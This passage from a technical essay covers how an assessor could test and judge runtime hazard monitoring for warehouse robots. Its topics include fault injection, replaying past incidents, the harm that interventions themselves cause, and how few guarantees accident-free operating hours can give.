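People's attention is even scarcer. If each of the 40 robots changed mode six times an hour and each confirmation took five seconds, the operator would spend 20 minutes of every hour confirming changes and would probably soon stop reading the requests. Requiring a person's confirmation only when somebody is within reach of the robot might reduce the 240 hourly requests to 12, which would take one minute.

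The timing of messages can help too. *Spatial–Temporal EEG Imaging for Dual-Loop Neuro-Adaptive Simulation* reports a simulation in which software estimated the mental load of a pilot and an engineer from their brain signals and held back the engineer's messages at bad moments. Overload fell from 14.2% to 7.6% of the session, and communication errors fell from 4.1 to 2.7 per session. The experiment counted any attempt to speak during a red signal as an error, so part of the drop in errors may only reflect engineers obeying the signal. Holding back messages would be dangerous if the software delayed an urgent one, so it should never delay a stop command.

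### Disagreements worth keeping

Some disagreement is useful because it exposes an error. If a picker reports a person in an aisle that the network records as empty, one of them is wrong, and engineers who investigate may learn about the yellow vests. Restoring consistency by overwriting one value with the other would destroy this evidence. In the earlier example, overwriting the technician's belief by telling her that robot 14 was now in normal mode would have made the records match while her hand was still beside the wheel.

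When the robot's belief differs from the supervisor's, the system can use the more cautious one to limit how the robot moves. It can keep both in the log, with their times and sources, until someone finds the cause. If several robots' beliefs differ from the supervisor's after battery changes, for example, the engineers should check the default mode before they blame the technicians.

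## Testing whether the runtime arrangement can be relied on

An assessor has to accept or reject the arrangement of monitors, a supervisor and a shared record before the robots may work among people. The assessor may work for the warehouse company, an insurer or a regulator, and usually receives a list of requirements with a claim that the design meets them.

Negri concludes that all eight requirements are "satisfied". But his status page lists the analysis, design and simulation as ongoing, and both the pilot and the field trial as "to be scheduled". "Satisfied" can therefore only mean that the design has a part intended to meet each requirement. Searches in October 2026 found no published results from the pilot or the field trial.

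| Target | Planned test | What a pass would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command within 100 ms in 95% of cases, 150 ms in all | Real controller connected to simulated surroundings | Slow responses concentrated in crowded scenes |
| 98% of hazards detected in 50,000 scenarios | Simulation | 1,000 misses, possibly all of people |
| Slowing to 0.5 m/s within 2 seconds of drift, unfamiliar input or a degraded sensor, every time | Fault injection | Faults that nobody thought to inject |
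| People still detected in 99% of scenarios with one sensor failed | Simulated sensor failures | Misses beside and behind the robot |
| 95% of interventions effective; under 2% create a new hazard | Analysis after each intervention | More hazards created than removed |
| Every safety command delivered within 50 ms | Communication stress test | Longer interference than the testers tried |
| Position error under 0.2 m for 99% of the time | Comparison with the true position | Larger errors for 14 minutes a day |
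| Live safety figures; investigation within 24 hours if one worsens by over 5% | Audit of logs | A day of normal driving before anyone investigates |

Negri says the baseline robot meets the first two targets without a supervisor. But in his own scenarios it has delays of 116 and 180 milliseconds, and an accuracy of 91.7% under the new lamps. The assessor should ask for results under those conditions. The plan also begins with "10k+" simulated scenarios, which may be only a fifth of the number the second target requires.

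### Breaking each assumption on purpose

Testers can use the list of recorded assumptions as a test plan by making each assumption false in turn. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying five things for every monitored condition: the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event. A test passes only if the signal crosses the threshold, the response comes before the deadline, and the person with authority to resolve the event learns of it.

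Some of these tests check people more than equipment. To test the limit on fleet size, for example, someone can submit a purchase order for a 21st robot and see whether the fleet manager objects. If the order goes through, the monitoring is documented but not carried out.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) says that monitors need to detect both sudden changes, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, and slow ones. Testers can create a sudden change by switching off the lights in an aisle. To test for a slow change without waiting three months for the lamps to change colour, they can recolour recorded images in steps of 100 kelvin, from 4,000 to 5,500, and note the step at which the alarm goes off. If engineers recalibrate the monitor every month in service, the test has to include the recalibrations.

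### Injecting faults

Negri's third target requires the robot to slow down in 100% of fault injection trials but sets no number of trials. If the robot slows down in 59 out of 59 trials, the assessor can be 95% confident that it would do so at least 95% of the time. Showing 99% with the same confidence takes 299 trials without a failure, and 99.9% takes about 3,000. These numbers apply to each kind of fault separately.

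Partial faults make better tests than complete ones because they are harder to detect. A laser scanner whose signal has fallen from 35 to 18 decibels still returns plausible measurements. When testers disable the scanner completely, they should bring a dummy towards the robot from the side, because the remaining camera faces forward.

In Negri's scenario of the lost emergency stop, radio interference blocks the stop message, but the watchdog, a timer that should react when regular messages cease, doesn't trip. A tester who cut the whole radio link would probably trip the watchdog, and could record a pass and miss this failure. A harder test is to drop only the stop command and let all other messages through.

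The supervisor needs fault tests too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists ways monitors fail, including stale information, wrong thresholds, interrupted service and too many alerts. Testers can freeze the supervisor, feed it minute-old data, or trigger 40 warnings at once. The robot's own emergency stop should work throughout these tests.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calls for testing safeguards together as well as individually, because one failure can disable several of them. Suppose a robot's laser scanner and radio draw power from the same circuit. Each could pass its own test, yet a drop in voltage would leave the robot unable to measure distances or receive a stop command.

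### Replaying past incidents

A recording of a real near miss lets testers check whether the new arrangement would have prevented it. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, did this with a simulated car:

1. The driving software, a neural network, drove without a safety monitor until it crashed or arrived, while the simulator recorded every action.
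2. The simulator replayed the same actions with the monitor watching but unable to brake. Any alert at this stage counted as a false alarm.
3. Two seconds before the recorded crash, the monitor gained control of the brakes.
4. The researchers counted the share of crashes it prevented.

Without the restriction in the second step, an early false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and the test would have shown nothing about the monitor. The researchers used 2,400 trips for each of five versions of the driving software. The monitor prevented between 54% and 76% of the crashes, depending on the version and the traffic.

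A new site has few near misses of its own, so testers can adapt incidents from elsewhere. A test based on the Kandahar bombing could involve changing a robot's battery in the middle of a task. One based on the San Francisco power cut could have every robot request help within the same ten minutes. For Bhopal, a tester could ask a shift supervisor to loosen an alarm threshold and see whether anyone reviews the change.

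### Creating disagreement between actors

Testers can also use the lost emergency stop to examine mismatches between the actors' pictures of the situation. A dummy stands in for the technician, the operator presses stop for robot 14, and a tester blocks the message. The operator then believes the robot has stopped, but the robot has no record of a command. Testers measure how long a person or program takes to detect the mismatch and how far the robot travels in that time.

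Other tests can start from a repair. Testers can have a technician scan robot 41 when the record says 14, or have one of two technicians leave while the other is still at work. To test whether the independent voltage sensor works, they can also force the motor switch closed so that every display shows a hold while the wheels have power.

Staff should know that tests take place but not when, and some tests should happen at night. During a test, someone can blank the operator's screen and ask which robots are on hold. The arrangement passes if the robot enters the more restrictive mode before anyone relies on it.

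### Counting the harm that interventions do

A supervisor could meet Negri's fifth target and still do more harm than good. Suppose it intervenes 1,000 times and only ten of those interventions respond to a real danger, which is plausible because many alarms are false when danger is rare. If it succeeds 95% of the time, it removes nine or ten hazards, but the target allows it to create nearly 20. At that rate, it removes more hazards than it creates only if more than about 2% of its interventions respond to a real danger. The new hazards may be milder, such as a blocked aisle, so the assessor should compare the severity of the hazards as well as their number.

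It is also unclear what counts as an effective intervention. If a robot stops when nobody is in its way, nothing goes wrong afterwards, and a careless analyst could record the stop as a success. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out that a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. They recommend a rule fixed in advance, such as "the intervention was needed if carrying on would have broken the safety condition". Analysts can usually tell from later data whether a monitor that did not intervene should have. If it did intervene, they have to reconstruct from the log what would have happened otherwise. The result depends on how they model the movements of people nearby, so some cases will stay uncertain.

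The log must also separate false alarms from missed hazards. Salako and Muhammad calculated how a single failure affects an assessor who had become 95% confident in a monitor. They used conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the least favourable starting beliefs that fit what the assessor can justify. When the log recorded only that a failure had occurred, enough correct decisions afterwards restored the 95% confidence. When the log also identified the type of failure, no number of correct decisions could restore it, even though the assessor's justified beliefs were the same. The vaguer log therefore led to a more favourable assessment of the same monitor. The difference arose because those beliefs allowed for the possibility that a good monitor almost never makes that kind of error, in which case one example suggests that the monitor is bad. Confidence could recover once the assessor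 had evidence that even good monitors make each kind of error at some minimum rate.

Terrosi and colleagues left out the harm that a monitor's interventions can cause. In their replay, the monitor could only prevent crashes, but hard braking on a real road can lead to a rear-end collision, which they call frequent in road tests of some autonomous vehicles. An assessor given a result from such a replay should ask for a separate test of the harm caused by braking.

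### The thousand misses

The network can detect 98% of hazards in 50,000 scenarios and still miss 1,000. The assessor should ask to see each miss and find out what the object was, how close it came, how long the miss lasted and what the robot did next. Missing a pallet for one frame at 20 m is harmless, but failing to detect a person before contact is a reason to reject the arrangement, unless another safeguard stopped the robot.

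The misses also matter because encounters are common. If 40 robots each meet ten people an hour, they have 9,600 encounters a day. At a 2% miss rate, the network would fail to detect the person in 192 of them, and something else would have to prevent a collision.

The test can overstate how well the network will perform on site if conditions it handles badly are rarer in the scenarios than in the building. Suppose 100 of the 50,000 scenarios include a yellow vest, the network misses all of these and 900 others, and 10% of the staff in the building wear such vests. The network scores 98% in the test but would detect only about 88% of the staff. The assessor should therefore have the results recalculated with the proportions found on site. Rare conditions may need more scenarios before this is done. Herd and colleagues' driving images contained a single truck on a foggy night, which the network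 missed, but one truck is too few to give a reliable detection rate.

### What hours without an accident can show

In Negri's pilot, ten robots running around the clock for 30 days would accumulate 7,200 robot-hours. Suppose accidents occur independently at a constant rate λ. The probability of none in T hours is then e^(−λT). Rates that would make this probability less than 5% can be ruled out with 95% confidence, which gives an upper limit of:

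λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

For the pilot, this is 3 / 7,200, or one accident in 2,400 robot-hours. Even with no accidents, the pilot could not rule out this rate, which would mean an accident every two and a half days in a zone of 40 robots.

The field trial, with 120 robots for six months, would give about 526,000 robot-hours. With no accidents, the upper limit on the accident rate would be about 6 per million hours, and a single accident would raise it to about 9. Negri writes of robots "at scale (1M+)", and a million robots running continuously at the limit of 6 would have about six accidents an hour.

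This is an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower. Amazon has over a million robots, but many of its mobile units work in restricted areas away from staff, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026). Still, a trial of this size cannot provide the missing evidence. The 120 robots would have to run for about 25,000 years without an accident to show, with the same confidence, that a million robots would have at most one a year.

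The company can instead expand the fleet in stages as evidence accumulates. Salako and Muhammad mention earlier work on such a scheme, in which a small initial deployment limits the harm if the system proves worse than expected. But each expansion also changes the operating conditions. Negri's robots respond much more slowly in a larger fleet, so operating hours from a smaller fleet would provide little evidence about a larger one.

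### Why a change weakens the evidence

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested, and that every new version of a self-driving car needs some testing on the road. If engineers retrained the robots' network every quarter, the six-month trial would cover two networks for about 263,000 hours each. The limit for each would be about 11 accidents per million hours instead of 6.

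A better network can make a robot less safe. Terrosi and colleagues found this with a simulated car on streets with extra vehicles. With the monitor off, more training cut the car's crash rate by 26%. But the monitor handled the remaining hazards badly, and the share of crashes it prevented fell from 75% to 60%. With the monitor on, the better-trained car therefore crashed 18% more often than the earlier version. Averaged over all traffic conditions, an assessor who reused the monitor's old score would have underestimated the new crash rate by 39%. The study shows that the network and the monitor need a joint test after every retraining, but it doesn't show how common the problem is, because the car was immature and crashed far more often than any real product would.

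A change of surroundings has a similar effect. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give the example of an unchanged car moving from winter to summer driving in the same city. If an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide only as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. Additional winter driving adds less and less evidence because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable. They leave changes to the car for later work, although *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) had extended the same family of methods to new versions.

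Sometimes the system and the place it operates change at once. Engadget's *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous* describes a new version of a robot that previously worked only in dock areas. The new version, which Amazon is still piloting in its labs, takes instructions in plain language and can work throughout the warehouse. An accident-free record from the docks would be weak evidence that the new version is safe.

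### Accidents with and without runtime hazard analysis

Searches up to October 2026 found no study that compares accidents or near misses at a working site with and without runtime hazard analysis. Terrosi and colleagues come closest with a simulation, but they test a simple braking monitor and exclude any harm the monitor might do. *Safe-ROS* (2025) reports that an independent supervisor can prevent unsafe outcomes on a nuclear inspection robot, based on tests in simulation and a laboratory, but states that safety claims would need a full safety argument. Abeywickrama and colleagues have no runtime results yet.

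A study of Amazon's warehouses by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, reported by IBTimes UK, compares sites with and without robots, drawing partly on records from 2016 to 2019. Sites with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones, including strains, and the researchers found evidence that faster work contributed to the increase. The comparison doesn't prove that robots caused either difference, but it suggests that an assessor should count strains as well as collisions. None of Negri's three hazards concerns the pace of work, so an analysis based on them could miss injuries from trying to keep up with the robots. A supervisor could add to that pressure if pickers had to catch up after every slowdown.

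Near misses are much more common than accidents, so a trial that counts them would not need decades. Suppose robots without the supervisor make one late stop per 200 hours and the supervisor halves that rate. Over 30 days, ten robots without it would make about 36 late stops and ten with it about 18. If the stops are independent, a trial of this size would detect the difference roughly two times in three, and a trial twice as long about nine times in ten. With a comparison group, Negri's pilot could test whether the supervisor reduces late stops.

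### Findings that should stop acceptance

Any of the following should lead the assessor to reject the arrangement until the company has corrected the problem and repeated the test:

- In any test, a person stayed undetected until contact and no other safeguard stopped the robot, whatever the average score.
- Testers broke a recorded assumption and nobody responded before the deadline.
- A robot moved while someone was relying on a hold.
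- One fault disabled both the perception network and the safeguard meant to catch its errors.
- The interventions did more harm than they prevented, or the log is too vague to tell.
- The tested network, monitor, fleet size or building differs from the one in the application, and nobody has shown that the difference is harmless.
- The company offers a design document or a summary score where the assessor asked for results.

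No new system has a record of accident-free hours, however, so the lack of one need not prevent a small trial, though it should limit the number of robots, their speed and the length of the approval. On the evidence published so far, an assessor could approve Negri's framework for a controlled pilot at most, and only after the fault and disagreement tests.
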